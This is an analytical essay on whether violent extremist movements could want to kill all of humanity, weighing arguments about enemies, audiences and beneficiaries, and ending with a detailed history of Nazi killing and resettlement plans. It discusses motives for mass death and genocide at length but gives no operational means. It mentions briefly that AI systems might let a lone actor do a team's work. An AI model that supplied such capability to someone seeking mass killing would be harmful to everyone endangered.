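# Could a malicious group want to kill everyone? The evidence from extremist movements

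## The claim and what wanting to kill everyone can mean

Omnicide is the killing of all human beings, including the killers. In *Who would destroy the world?*, the philosopher Torres (2016) dates serious worry about it to the end of the Second World War, when humanity first had the means to annihilate itself. Researchers have since written a great deal about the means, chiefly nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, but Torres complained that they had written very little about who would want to use them.

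Some people argue that no violent movement would want to kill everyone, however cruel it was to those it hated. A violent movement, they say, needs an enemy, because opposing that enemy gives it its purpose and its recruits. They add that it fights on behalf of a people, a faith or a class that it wants to survive and usually to rule, and killing everyone would kill that group too. They point to the Nazis, the Spanish Inquisition (the tribunal that tried suspected heretics in Spain from the late fifteenth century) and the Islamic State (the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014), all of which killed in the name of a community that they meant to preserve.

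In this absolute form, the claim is a common argument with no particular author. The scholars who come closest to it make a weaker claim. Torres writes that most terrorists would be unlikely to deliberately cause an existential catastrophe (an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects), because their goals depend on humanity surviving. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by annihilating humanity. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), who specialize in terrorism with unconventional weapons, raise the same doubt in *Existential Terrorism*. They ask what cause destroying the world could possibly serve, then identify several that it might.

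The question is whether no violent movement wants to kill everyone, or whether most don't but some might. Here, a movement is "enemy-defined" if its aims and identity rest on opposition to a particular group and it intends its own side to survive. Such a movement, almost by definition, does not want to kill everyone. People still dispute whether every violent movement is enemy-defined, and how the argument applies to individuals, who can act without a movement.

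### Four aims

Much of the disagreement arises because people use "wanting to kill everyone" for aims that differ in whom the killer wants to spare.

The most familiar aim is to kill an enemy group, which can mean killing enormous numbers of people. According to CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the militant Saudi cleric Nasir bin Hamd al-Fahd issued a fatwa (a religious ruling) in May 2003 that sanctioned using weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of civilians from one nation, the United States.

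Near-total killing means killing everyone except a group the killers want to survive. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of RISE, a radical environmental group that wanted to kill all humans except a few like-minded revolutionaries, whose descendants would repopulate the planet. Omnicide means killing everyone, without exception. Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss the Gaia Liberation Front, whose manifesto described humankind as a "virus" and a "cancer" that had to be eliminated.

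Finally, someone may pursue an ordinary goal while accepting that everyone might die as a side effect. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, imagines a state that fires nuclear missiles to win regional or global power. Its leaders would have to guess how many missiles would subdue other governments without causing a nuclear winter (a collapse of the climate and harvests) severe enough to kill everyone.

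Writers disagree about how to classify such a case. Torres calls it error, because the state did not want the catastrophe. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, would call it intentional omnicide as long as somebody meant to kill somebody. They borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a killer who aims at one person and hits many has murdered them all. That doctrine determines who is to blame, but Torres's classification better reflects what people want. It should also distinguish leaders who foresee the risk and launch anyway, and so accept everyone's death, from leaders who never thought of it.

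Aims are also separate from motives. In *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, Torres (2023) treats the two as largely independent and lists four possible goals: killing a large part of the population, destroying civilisation, triggering global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. Among radical environmentalists, Ted Kaczynski (the American known as the Unabomber), RISE and the Gaia Liberation Front all acted or wrote in defence of nature. But Kaczynski wanted to dismantle technological society, RISE wanted nearly everyone dead, and the Gaia Liberation Front wanted no humans left, so the motive alone does not show whether someone wants extinction.

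Authors define "omnicide" differently. Critch and Tsimerman apply it to any event that kills all or almost all humans. Torres calls an agent omnicidal if it wants every *other* human to die, and reserves "true omnicide" for agents who would also give up their own lives. *Agential Risks*, which Torres published in August 2016, lists the Islamic State among movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". Torres's essay of that December uses the same group as an example of the opposite, because weapons of total destruction would interfere with its plan for Muslim control of the Middle East. The August paper recounts a prophecy in which a Muslim army wins a great battle and God casts those who reject Islam into hellfire. That outcome leaves survivors, or at least a saved group, so it is not omnicide in the strict sense.

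### Terrorism without an audience

Kallenborn and Ackerman coined the term existential terrorism for the extreme end of this range. They apply it to terrorists who aim at human extinction, a global collapse of civilisation, or something so close to either that the difference does not matter. They also define it more broadly, as action by a non-state group or an individual that might, intentionally or not, result in existential harm to humanity. Only the narrower definition requires the terrorist to want the catastrophe, so under the broader one a group with ordinary political aims can commit existential terrorism by accident.

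The idea of terrorists who want to kill everyone is hard to fit into the usual understanding of terrorism. Many definitions, such as the FBI's, include an attempt to intimidate or coerce. On this view a bombing sends a message, so there must be survivors to receive it. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask who would receive the message if every human were dead. They answer that the intention to send one is what matters, and that a killer might be addressing God, nature or some later species. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, was addressing living people when it tried to start a world war, because it needed them to react. In the end Kallenborn and Ackerman set the problem aside and include any extremist violence by a non-state actor, even if scholars with a stricter definition would call it mass murder.

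If terrorism is defined as violence meant to sway an audience, the claim that no terrorist wants everyone dead is true by definition, regardless of how violent people think. A man who wants to end all human life and has nobody to persuade would not count as a terrorist. His attacks may also be missing from the data, depending on who compiles them. The Global Terrorism Database, a widely used catalogue of attacks, does not strictly require evidence of coercion or of a message, but a catalogue built on the FBI's definition would require it.

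### The doomsday button

In *Agential Risks*, Torres offers a way to identify omnicidal people regardless of what anyone calls them. Torres imagines a future in which every citizen of Earth has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it on purpose. Anyone who did so to cause extinction would have to place no value on their own survival after the catastrophe, which Torres calls being suicidal, and would have to want every other human to die.

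Few of the groups usually suspected of wanting to kill everyone combine that wish with a willingness to die. Torres thinks North Korea and al-Qaeda want to change humanity and still exist afterwards. Suicide bombers and kamikaze pilots give up their own lives so that their group may live. Members of Heaven's Gate, an American religious group, were willing to die but did not want to kill everyone else. In March 1997, 39 of them killed themselves, believing they would board a spacecraft trailing a comet. As of 2016, Torres knew of no notable group that had combined the two tendencies, but thought one could still emerge.

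This is a considerable concession to the claim from someone who takes the danger seriously. But Torres wrongly equates devaluing one's survival with being suicidal. A believer who expects to pass into a better existence when the world ends may have no wish to die, and might gladly bring that end about.

Most of the candidates whom Torres does expect to press the button are individuals. Torres judges, for instance, that the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999 would plausibly have pressed it if they had extended their hatred of their schoolmates to the whole world. That judgment depends mostly on the condition. Nobody can observe what a dead attacker would have done with a button, and a willingness to murder classmates is poor evidence of a willingness to murder strangers on every continent.

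The test has two other limits. First, pressing a button takes no effort. A real attempt to kill everyone would take money, skill, years of work and probably helpers who shared the aim, so more people would surely press a button than make such an attempt. Second, Torres's button identifies only people who would kill everyone, including themselves. The members of RISE would not have pressed it, because it would have killed them too, but they might well have pressed one that spared them. Torres thinks Kaczynski would probably have pressed a button that brought down technological civilisation. Judging RISE and Kaczynski by their refusal of the first button would badly underestimate the danger they posed.

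### Wish and ability

Motive matters because a deliberate catastrophe requires someone who wants to cause it as well as the means. Torres illustrates this with two imaginary worlds. In world A, virtually every citizen has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, there is only one such weapon, and only a quarter of the population can get it. If A's inhabitants are peaceable and B's are psychopaths, B is clearly the worse place to live, even though fewer people there can get such a weapon. The example is persuasive as far as it goes, but A's safety would be fragile, since a single exception among its peaceful citizens could be enough to destroy the world.

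Few people have both the wish and the ability to kill on a large scale. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. His answer is that most people do not want to commit it and are busy. The article adds that those who do want to rarely have the deep biological expertise and the resources to build and deploy a lethal bioweapon.

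A person's aim also limits which methods are useful to them. Kallenborn and Ackerman observe that RISE, which planned to repopulate the planet, had no use for a method that would leave it uninhabitable. Torres applies the same reasoning to negative utilitarians, who hold that people should minimise suffering. One who concluded that humanity should end would want a weapon likely to kill everyone, because killing half and leaving the rest in misery would increase suffering. Such a person might never attempt a smaller attack, so the absence of smaller attacks is only weak evidence that no such person exists.

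The claim concerns only what people do on purpose, not accidents. In a hypothetical example from Torres, 500 people have access to a doomsday button, and each has a 1 per cent chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that nobody presses it is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.7 per cent. Catastrophe within the decade would be more than 99 per cent likely even if none of the 500 wanted to harm anyone.

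### Extinction and mass death

The claim matters much more for extinction than for catastrophes that kill millions. If every violent movement wants its own side to live, no movement would deliberately cause extinction, but a movement that targets a particular enemy could still want to kill all of that enemy's members. CTC Sentinel reports that al-Qaeda's leaders wanted to learn about the most lethal weapons and had connections to scientists who appeared to share their outlook, which is alarming even if they did not want to end humanity. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, writes in an essay quoted by Transformer that if many malicious people had an easy way to kill millions, sooner or later one of them would use it. His concern also doesn't depend on anyone wanting extinction.

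Killing on that scale would still usually fall far short of extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman give the example of a terrorist nuclear bomb in New York City, which would be a catastrophe but would not threaten the species, except perhaps through third- or fourth-order consequences. They take such consequences seriously and call them systemic harm. For example, a group might kill many people with an engineered pathogen, and governments might respond by halting research in synthetic biology. Scientists might then lack the tools to deal with a far worse natural pandemic, a disaster the group never wanted. They regard this chain as highly contingent, and they rate the present likelihood of every route from terrorism to the destruction of civilisation as very low.

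Kallenborn and Ackerman count causing the collapse of civilisation, as well as human extinction, as existential terrorism. The argument that a movement would want its own people to survive is a much weaker reason to rule out collapse, because the movement could still want cities, industry and governments gone. Some of the anarcho-primitivists they describe would be content to send humanity back to the Stone Age.

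## Why a movement might need an enemy and survivors

People who say that no violent movement would want everyone dead usually combine several arguments. These need to be considered separately because refuting one may not refute the others.

### Somebody has to enjoy the victory

A movement kills to bring about something, such as an independent country or a classless society, that needs people to live in it. If nobody survives, the movement has failed by its own standard. Torres applies this reasoning to nationalist, separatist, anarchist and Marxist terrorists, such as the Irish Republican Army. States have the same reason for restraint. North Korea's leaders may fantasise about world domination, Torres writes, but a nuclear winter would make it harder for the regime to control large territories.

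This is a good argument, but it applies only to the people a movement wants to benefit. A movement that fights for a nation has a reason to keep that nation alive, but not necessarily anyone else. The beneficiaries can also be very few, as they were for RISE. The argument therefore counts heavily against omnicide but hardly at all against near-total killing.

The argument also assumes that movements can tell what will hurt their own side, but their record of judging this is poor. *Ideology and Mass Killing* (Leader Maynard, 2022), a study of why regimes and armed groups massacre civilians, describes several campaigns that harmed the people who ordered them. Stalin's purge of the Red Army left it desperately weak when the Nazis invaded four years later. In the 1970s, Guatemala's military regime answered a guerrilla insurgency by massacring Maya communities, and many Maya responded by joining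 the guerrillas. The people who planned these killings expected to benefit from them, and a movement planning an epidemic could also misjudge the harm to its own side.

A beneficiary also doesn't have to be a living person. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe what they call cathartic utopianism, the belief that a corrupt world must be destroyed to make way for a better one. Many people who hold it expect a select few to survive and rebuild. Others accept that all physical life will end but trust that something immortal will remain or pass to a higher level of existence. They see the beneficiaries as souls, which everyone's death would not harm. Someone else might act for the sake of a god or other species. A negative utilitarian needs no beneficiary, because the goal is to end suffering.

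Most political programmes need living beneficiaries, but some causes don't. Believing in such a cause doesn't make a person violent. Kallenborn and Ackerman see danger only in believers who think they themselves must bring on a catastrophe. Those who expect outside forces to cause it are generally content to prepare and wait.

### Somebody has to be watching

In 1975, Brian Jenkins, an analyst at the American research organisation RAND, told a meeting at Los Alamos that terrorists "want a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead" (Los Angeles Times, 2008). Jenkins (1975) argued in *Will Terrorists Go Nuclear?* that terrorists gain power by spreading fear, which wins publicity for their cause. Anything nuclear would attract them because the word frightens people, but most had no interest in destruction on a vast scale, and a hoax might be enough. Jenkins (1976) added in *Terrorism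 and the Nuclear Safeguards Issue* that mass casualties could alienate the population, and he ranked the detonation of a nuclear bomb among the least likely threats.

Jenkins described two restraints. Terrorists need a living audience to frighten, and they risk losing sympathisers if they kill too many people. The second is a much tighter limit, because a group can disgust its own supporters by killing a few dozen people. The need for an audience would only begin to restrain a group that was close to killing everyone, since terrorists could kill a million people and still have billions watching.

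Jenkins later concluded in *The New Age of Terrorism* (2006) that the restraints had weakened. Older groups had a moral sense and a self-image to protect, wanted to stay united, and feared that public outrage would bring a crackdown. But in long, brutal conflicts the more squeamish members dropped out. Terrorism became so commonplace that groups had to kill more people to make headlines, and ethnic hatred and religious fanaticism replaced political agendas. He wrote that many terrorists now wanted "a lot of people watching and a lot of people dead". The worst attacks killed tens of people in the 1970s, hundreds in the 1980s, and thousands on 11 September 2001.

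He rightly warned against extrapolating from this trend. Another tenfold rise would have meant an attack that killed tens of thousands of people in the 2010s, and no attack that decade killed that many.

A decade before Jenkins's revision, *Holy Terror* (Hoffman, 1995) explained why one kind of terrorist might not care about sympathisers. Hoffman found religious groups far more lethal than secular ones, and attributed this to their view of violence as a divine duty or a sacramental act, which they take from sacred texts and the clergy. If they kill as a form of worship, they are acting for God rather than for human sympathisers, so they have no need to limit the death toll to keep support.

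This removes the limit that worldly sympathisers set, but it does not make everyone a target, because a duty to kill unbelievers does not extend to believers. Jenkins observed that even the most fanatical jihadists, whom he thought ready to murder millions, argued among themselves about Muslim casualties and about whether Shia Muslims were apostates or potential allies.

It is hard to tell how much of the older groups' restraint was choice, since they lacked the weapons to do much worse. One case suggests it was partly choice. In *Catastrophe Update*, a review of Jenkins's 2008 book on nuclear terrorism, Miller repeats Jenkins's point that Chechen separatists apparently made a dirty bomb (a device that scatters radioactive material) in 1995 and never tried to set it off.

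But separatists want something from living people, such as a government's withdrawal or a population's support. A group needs an audience when it cannot get what it wants by force alone. If all it wants is for people to die, it doesn't need to persuade anyone, so we can infer little from the Chechen case about what it would do.

### Whether humanity can have an enemy

The best-known defence of the idea that a movement needs an enemy is *The Concept of the Political* (1932), by the German jurist Carl Schmitt. Schmitt argued that the distinction between friend and enemy marks out politics, as the distinction between good and evil marks out morality. An enemy in his sense is public, meaning a group of people who could, at least potentially, fight another group. Its members need not be wicked or personally hated, only so alien that conflict with them, by which Schmitt meant physical killing,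 is possible in the extreme case.

Schmitt concluded that a political community can exist only alongside another one. A completely pacified planet would have no politics, and a state that embraced all of humanity could not really be a state. He wrote that humanity as a whole cannot wage war because "it has no enemy, at least not on this planet".

One argument is that a movement that needs its enemy in order to exist cannot want to annihilate that enemy. *The real enmity of Carl Schmitt's concept of the political*, a scholarly article on his theory of war, similarly concludes that because politics requires both friend and enemy, political warfare must aim to defeat the enemy and cannot aim to physically annihilate it.

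That argument is about the meaning of "political", and it doesn't stop a movement from trying to destroy its enemy. Schmitt himself describes wars of annihilation. When people believe they are fighting humanity's last war, he writes, they turn the enemy into a monster they must destroy utterly, and the war becomes unusually inhuman. He thinks such a war goes beyond the limits of politics but is still possible. The Nazi murder of Europe's Jews shows that a movement can define itself against a group and also try to wipe it out.

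A movement may need its enemy only while the struggle lasts. Schmitt notes that Marxists treated the state as a means of reaching a classless and then a stateless society, so they looked forward to the end of the conflict that defined them. The world without enemies that he describes still has culture, economics, law, art and entertainment. A victorious people could live happily in it, even if the movement that won the war had nothing left to do. Some leaders might prefer to keep an enemy because their power depends on one, but they could also find a new enemy among the people they had so far spared, and the killing would then spread.

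The second argument is that nobody could be at war with all of humanity. Schmitt's sentence does not establish this, because he was criticizing states that claim to fight for mankind and so treat their opponents as outside it. Kumankov (2015) reads him as saying that calling a war humane is either a logical fallacy or a rhetorical trick. Whether one part of humanity could declare all the rest its enemy is a separate question.

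Schmitt's theory seems to allow a small group to have the rest of humanity as its enemy. He imagines all mankind dividing into a proletarian and a bourgeois camp, with no other groupings left, and he never says the camps must be of similar size. He does require the enemy to be a body of people capable of fighting, which several billion strangers are not. But a sect that regards the whole outside world as a single conspiracy already believes it faces such a body.

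Omnicide fits the theory less well, because the killers would be among their own enemies. To be at war with every human being, they would need a non-human friend, such as a god or the rest of nature. The Gaia Liberation Front took roughly this position when its manifesto called humankind an "alien species" (quoted in Kallenborn and Ackerman).

### Loyalty without hatred

Schmitt was defining a concept, but psychologists have tested whether groups need enemies in practice and have mostly found that they don't. *The Psychology of Prejudice* (Brewer, 1999) contrasts two older views. The sociologist William Sumner argued in 1906 that loyalty within a group and hatred of outsiders grow together, while the psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1954 that attachment to one's own group comes first and can accompany anything from mild liking to hatred of other groups.

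Brewer's evidence favours Allport. She and Donald Campbell studied 30 ethnic groups in East Africa and found that almost all of them rated themselves above every other group on qualities such as honesty and trustworthiness. A group's opinion of itself had essentially no correlation with the distance it kept from others, whereas Sumner's view implies that the groups with the highest opinion of themselves should have kept the most distance. In laboratory experiments that sort strangers into arbitrary groups, people favour their own group when they hand out benefits, but they are reluctant to harm the other group, and the bias almost disappears when they hand out something unpleasant.

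Attachment to one's own group and hostility to outsiders do become linked under certain conditions, such as perceived threat. In a South African study that Brewer cites, Black Africans who identified more strongly with their own group had more negative attitudes to Afrikaners, but not to English-speaking whites or to whites in general. Brewer also names two other conditions: the belief that one's own moral rules are absolute, and leaders who exploit fear of outsiders to gain power. Violent movements tend to arise in these conditions, so most of them may well have enemies even though groups in general do not need them. Her measures were of attitudes and social distance, which are much weaker than willingness to kill.

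This research weakens the claim that a movement needs an enemy but strengthens the claim that it needs survivors. If people can be loyal to a group without an enemy, a movement could destroy its enemy without falling apart, so it would not have that reason to keep the enemy alive. But if attachment to one's own group comes first, most members will care about the group's survival above all, as the argument from beneficiaries assumes.

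Affection for humanity as a whole is a weaker safeguard. Brewer argues that people need both to belong and to be distinct, and that small, clearly bounded groups best satisfy both needs. Loyalty to humankind is possible but hard to sustain. Outsiders can also suffer without anyone hating them. Greenwald and Pettigrew (2014), in *With malice toward none*, conclude that favouritism towards one's own group is plausibly a more important basis for discrimination in the United States today than hostility. Their subject is ordinary discrimination, but the point applies to some degree to extremist groups too. A group that wanted the planet to itself could regard everyone else as not worth saving.

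In a footnote, Brewer considers the opposite case, in which someone hates a social group without identifying with a group of their own. She argues that this is an individual attitude, something like a phobia, and not group behaviour. A person who hates the whole human race would be an extreme example. Such people exist, but hatred alone gives them no group to act with.

### The group requirement

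Kallenborn and Ackerman base their main reason for reassurance on this difficulty. They concede that, among roughly 8 billion people, at least a handful will almost certainly decide that exterminating humanity is the answer to their problems. Severe depression, delusions or a private system of belief could each lead someone to that conclusion. But it is currently much harder for one person to cause a global catastrophe than for several people working together, who in most cases must all want the same thing.

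This condition rules out most of the reasons people join violent groups. Some join because a relative or lover has joined, and others for the thrill. Kallenborn and Ackerman assume that few if any of these motives would lead a person to accept the destruction of the world. That leaves ideology, which is a set of beliefs meant to be shared, and very few ideologies recommend extinction. Kallenborn and Ackerman name cathartic utopianism, extreme environmentalism and strong negative utilitarianism as the most plausible candidates, but add that no violent group has yet explicitly adopted strong negative utilitarianism.

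A shared doctrine matters because it helps people who want humanity gone find each other. Suppose, as an illustration, that one person in 10 million wants this, or about 800 people worldwide. If they were scattered at random, each would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding another among a thousand acquaintances. People do not meet at random, and a doctrine with a name, a text and a meeting place would greatly improve those odds. The difficulty of finding each other is therefore a strong safeguard only if such doctrines are rare.

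Research on mass killing gives the group requirement some support. Leader Maynard reports that mass killings have taken between 80 million and 200 million lives since the start of the twentieth century, and that mental illness and blind rage are rare among the perpetrators. A campaign that lasts for months or years needs the help or acquiescence of large parts of a society. The secret police forces, armies, insurgent groups and other organisations that carry it out sometimes treat psychopaths, sadists and people with uncontrollable hatred as liabilities, and go to great lengths to weed them out.

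Leader Maynard also argues that the ideas organisers use to justify mass killing to everyone else are mostly extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security. In his account, the perpetrators describe the victims as a threat and as criminals, and deny any shared identity with them. They present the killing as dutiful and soldierly, promise great benefits from it, and insist that there is no alternative. They act for a society, regime or group they identify with.

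Almost all of the arguments that have persuaded ordinary people to take part in mass murder would work for a sect that wanted to kill everyone outside it, but far fewer work when recruiting for omnicide. An extinctionist can call humanity a threat to other species and guilty of crimes against them, but he cannot easily deny his kinship with the victims, and he cannot promise his comrades that they will be safer afterwards.

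But all of this evidence comes from large campaigns, and a small group with an engineered pathogen would not need a society's consent. Leader Maynard cites research showing that most people avoid physically harming others and that soldiers often struggle to fire at the enemy, but someone who releases a pathogen never has to face a victim. Screening for sadists would also miss a calm, disciplined believer who thought extinction was an act of mercy.

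Kallenborn and Ackerman write that members must share the motive "in most cases", but helpers who each do one part of the work don't need to know what it is for. Kallenborn and Ackerman also note that new religious movements often practise social coercion, so a leader might take along followers who would never have chosen his aim themselves.

Some plans need hardly any helpers. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential spoiler" for an attack that stops others from averting a catastrophe. In their example, an asteroid is on course for Earth and a single sympathiser inside NASA sabotages the mission to deflect it. They doubt that the skills needed would be unusual, even among lone actors. But the saboteur needs a catastrophe already on its way, and large asteroids on a collision course are very rare.

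The requirement also depends on technology. If better tools, including AI systems, let one person do the work of a team, that person would no longer need others who shared the wish.

### Unlikely or impossible

Only the audience and friend–enemy arguments look like proofs that no group could want to kill everyone, and both depend on how terrorism and politics are defined. They could show at most that such a group is neither terrorist nor political in the strict sense, but it could still exist.

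The argument from beneficiaries comes closest to a proof about the world. A group that wants living people to enjoy its victory, and that understands what its weapon would do, cannot coherently aim to kill everyone. This applies to the great majority of violent movements, including every kind on Torres's list, but not to a group whose beneficiaries are souls, a god or other species. Such a group still has to find several capable people who share a rare belief and will act on it. This makes omnicidal groups unlikely, but only evidence about actual groups can show how unlikely.

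None of these arguments rules out a sect that wants almost everyone dead. Such a sect can want its own members to live, treat everyone else as the enemy and offer its recruits a share in the new world.

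## Whom the Nazis planned to kill and whom they meant to live

People who argue that violent movements want their own side to survive cite the Nazis more than any other example. The regime left enough records for historians to compare how many people it planned to kill with how many it killed, and to identify who would have lived on the land afterwards.

### The people they meant to kill

The regime's first systematic mass killing was of Germans. In autumn 1939, the officials running what they called "euthanasia" estimated that they would have to kill about one German in a thousand, or 65,000 to 70,000 patients in psychiatric institutions. By August 1941, when Hitler stopped the gassings after public protests, they had counted 70,273 deaths. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and by starvation, and historians generally put the final total above 200,000.

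The plan to kill the Jews was the most complete. On 20 January 1942 Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security and police office of the SS (the Nazi party's elite armed force), hosted a conference of senior officials at Wannsee in Berlin. The minutes, translated in Yad Vashem's *Reich Secret Document*, list about 11 million Jews by country, including those in Britain, Ireland and Switzerland, which Germany never conquered. GHDI, an online collection of German historical documents, notes that the killing was already well under way and that Adolf Eichmann, who recorded the meeting, used euphemisms to hide it. Germany and its allies murdered about 6 million Jews. Most of the others on the list survived because they lived or fled beyond Germany's reach.

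The regime set no overall figure for how many Roma to kill. In December 1942 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, ordered the deportation of most Roma in Germany to Auschwitz, although he wanted to spare a small number whom his researchers considered racially pure. Estimates of the Roma dead range from about 250,000 to 500,000.

The Hunger Plan would have killed more people than any of these programmes. *Chartbook 453 22 June 1941*, by the economic historian Tooze (2026), traces it to Herbert Backe, a senior official in the food ministry. Germany was running short of grain and wanted Ukraine's harvest, but Ukraine had little to spare because it fed the Soviet cities, which had grown enormously since 1928. Backe proposed to cut off the cities' grain and let their inhabitants starve.

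On 2 May 1941, seven weeks before Germany invaded the Soviet Union, officials from the main ministries discussed the plan with the armed forces' chief economic expert. They had "no doubt" that "many millions of people will be starved to death", according to the record in Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941). The record gives no exact number, but Backe put the "surplus population" at 20 to 30 million, and Himmler and Hermann Göring later repeated his figure. Under the army's guidelines, occupation officials were to expect many tens of millions of people to die or move to Siberia, and to refuse any request for food.

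According to *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, nobody denies that Backe, on Hitler's instructions, worked out ideas like those in the plan, but historians still disagree about the army's role and how far the ideas shaped its orders.

The Germans managed to starve people they held captive or could easily isolate. Tooze reports that by the end of 1941 they had taken 3.35 million Soviet prisoners, of whom 2.25 million were already dead. At least 600,000 had been shot, and most of the others died of hunger, cold and disease. In besieged Leningrad 653,000 people died in the first 11 months. The staff of the German 18th Army had compared starving the city with letting civilians leave, and thought the main drawbacks of starving it were bad publicity abroad and the effect on their own soldiers. Jenkins saw similar restraints in terrorists, but in Leningrad they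 did not prevent the starvation.

Elsewhere the plan mostly failed. The army had too few troops to seal off Kiev or Minsk, and it never captured Moscow or Leningrad. City dwellers bought food on the black market or moved in with relatives in the countryside, and some occupation officials saw no sense in provoking people they had to govern. The death toll fell far short of Backe's figure mainly because the Germans could not carry out the plan, and much less because they changed their minds.

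### Who would live on the land

Generalplan Ost, the "General Plan East", was the regime's long-term plan for the East. *Wissenschaft, Planung, Vertreibung*, a 2006 exhibition catalogue by Heinemann, Oberkrome and colleagues, counts five versions, which Himmler's planners drew up between 1940 and 1943. According to Tooze, the planners meant to remove 80 to 85 per cent of Poles, 75 per cent of Belarusians and 64 per cent of Ukrainians. They also wanted to empty the region around Leningrad completely.

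The lowest estimate was that 31 million people, not counting Jews, would be displaced. Estimates that allowed for population growth were closer to 45 million. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial and research centre, gives western Siberia as the destination. Tooze says the planners never settled on a destination but must have known the removals would cause mass death. A further 14 million people would have stayed as slave labourers.

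The versions of the plan differed in their methods. Tooze attributes the removals to the plan that Konrad Meyer, a professor of agriculture and SS officer, completed in 1942. Heinemann and colleagues instead trace the deportation of 31 million people to a November 1941 draft by Heydrich's office. They write that Meyer wanted to move local people onto collective farmland within the conquered territory, while forced labour and the emptying of the cities reduced their numbers. They conclude that this plan too would have meant murdering or starving a large part of the population.

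The planners described the people who would inherit the land in far more detail than they described the victims. Tooze gives at least 10 million German settlers over 20 to 30 years, while Heinemann and colleagues give 5 million for Meyer's version. Meyer wanted to settle 220,000 families from overcrowded farming districts, 220,000 young couples and at least 2 million colonists from German cities. A typical family would receive at least 20 hectares, and SS veterans would run larger estates with Slavic labourers. The planners also hoped to attract people from western Europe whom they considered Germanic. They designed model villages that looked as if they dated from before 1850 but had electricity, telephones and modern swimming pools. The state was to pay 67 billion Reichsmarks of the cost, about two-thirds of Germany's national income in 1941.

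| Programme | What the regime planned | What it carried out |
|---|---|---|
| "Euthanasia" | 65,000 to 70,000 deaths | 70,273 deaths by August 1941, more than 200,000 by 1945 |
| Murder of the Jews | About 11 million deaths | About 6 million deaths |
| Murder of the Roma | No overall figure | About 250,000 to 500,000 deaths |
| Hunger Plan | 20 to 30 million deaths | Up to 1.65 million Soviet prisoners dead by the end of 1941, other than those shot, and as many as 700,000 civilians in Leningrad by 1944 |
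| Generalplan Ost | 31 to 45 million people removed, many of whom would have died | About 800,000 non-Jewish Poles expelled to make room for settlers |

The rows overlap because many of the people the Hunger Plan would have starved lived in territory that Generalplan Ost would have cleared. Goldhagen (2009), in *Our Age of Suffering*, estimates that Hitler killed perhaps 20 million people. Even if we add up the highest figure for every plan, ignore the overlap and assume that every displaced person died, the total is below 90 million, less than 4 per cent of the roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1940. The Nazis planned one of the largest massacres in history, but it was far from a plan to kill nearly everyone.

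### How the list of victims grew

The regime's plans in 1940 fell far short of what it later did. In a secret memorandum to Hitler that May, Himmler (1940, *Himmler on the Treatment of Ethnic Groups and Jews in the East*) hoped that all Jews would emigrate to Africa or some other colony, and he rejected the physical destruction of a people as "un-Germanic and impossible". According to *Himmler writes crucial memo*, an article on the document's background, the SS was not yet certain what to do with the 2 million Jews of western Poland.

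The deportations soon stalled. One early plan would have removed 1 million Jews and 3.4 million Poles from the Polish territory that Germany annexed, but by the end of 1940 the SS had displaced only 305,000 people. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, SS and police units began shooting Jews in large numbers. Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland, had tried to send its Jews further east. That December he told his officials that the reply had been "liquidate them yourselves", according to the Nuremberg trial transcript reproduced by PHDN (1945), a French history website.

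The officials planning the fate of the Slavs took the murder of the Jews for granted. In April 1942 an official in the ministry for the occupied East pointed out that the population figures in Generalplan Ost made sense only if 5 to 6 million Jews had already been "removed". The historian Christoph Kamissek quotes the comment in an article on Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history-education website.

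By the end of 1942, officials were talking about physically annihilating Poles and Ukrainians too. That December, Wilhelm Hagen, a German doctor in Warsaw, wrote to Hitler about a plan to resettle 200,000 Poles and kill a third of them "as with the Jews". Holocaust Controversies (2019), a blog that rebuts Holocaust denial, notes that Hagen was reporting what he had heard about the Zamość region. His letter is therefore only second-hand evidence of the plan, but it shows that a well-placed official took it seriously enough to protest.

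The SS's actions in Zamość were somewhat different but still murderous. It sent Poles who could work to forced labour, and many children and old people to villages whose Jewish inhabitants it had already gassed. The people it judged most dangerous went to Auschwitz and Majdanek. Armed resistance forced the SS to abandon the experiment by the summer of 1943.

Historians disagree about what drove this escalation. Kamissek argues that there was no master plan. Conquest opened possibilities the planners had not expected, and the occupiers answered each problem of deporting millions of people in wartime with something more radical. Goldhagen thinks the killers already had the wish to kill and war gave them the opportunity. In 1935 Hitler told the head of the Reich's doctors that he would enforce "euthanasia" if war came, because the churches would then find it harder to object. Goldhagen adds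 that if victory alone made people want to exterminate their enemies, the Germans would have exterminated the French in 1940.

Both views are probably partly right. The "euthanasia" remark shows that Hitler sometimes postponed an aim he already had, so a movement's early conduct may conceal what it wants. But the plans for the Jews do seem to have changed as emigration and deportation failed. An outsider in 1940 could not have known whether an aim had been postponed or had not yet formed, and either could have led to mass murder once the regime had the power to carry it out. A movement's early statements are therefore a poor guide to how many people it will eventually kill.

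A group's beliefs help predict whom it will spare. The Nazis' killing spread from disabled Germans to Jews, Roma and Slavs, all of whom Nazi doctrine already ranked as inferior or dangerous, while the regime's plans for Germans became more generous. The list of people it would accept as Germans also grew. Tooze reports that in 1940 the authorities considered only 1 million of the 8.53 million Poles in the annexed territory fit for inclusion. Heinemann and colleagues count 2.8 million people on the list by 1944. So the escalation does not show that the regime would eventually have turned on everyone.

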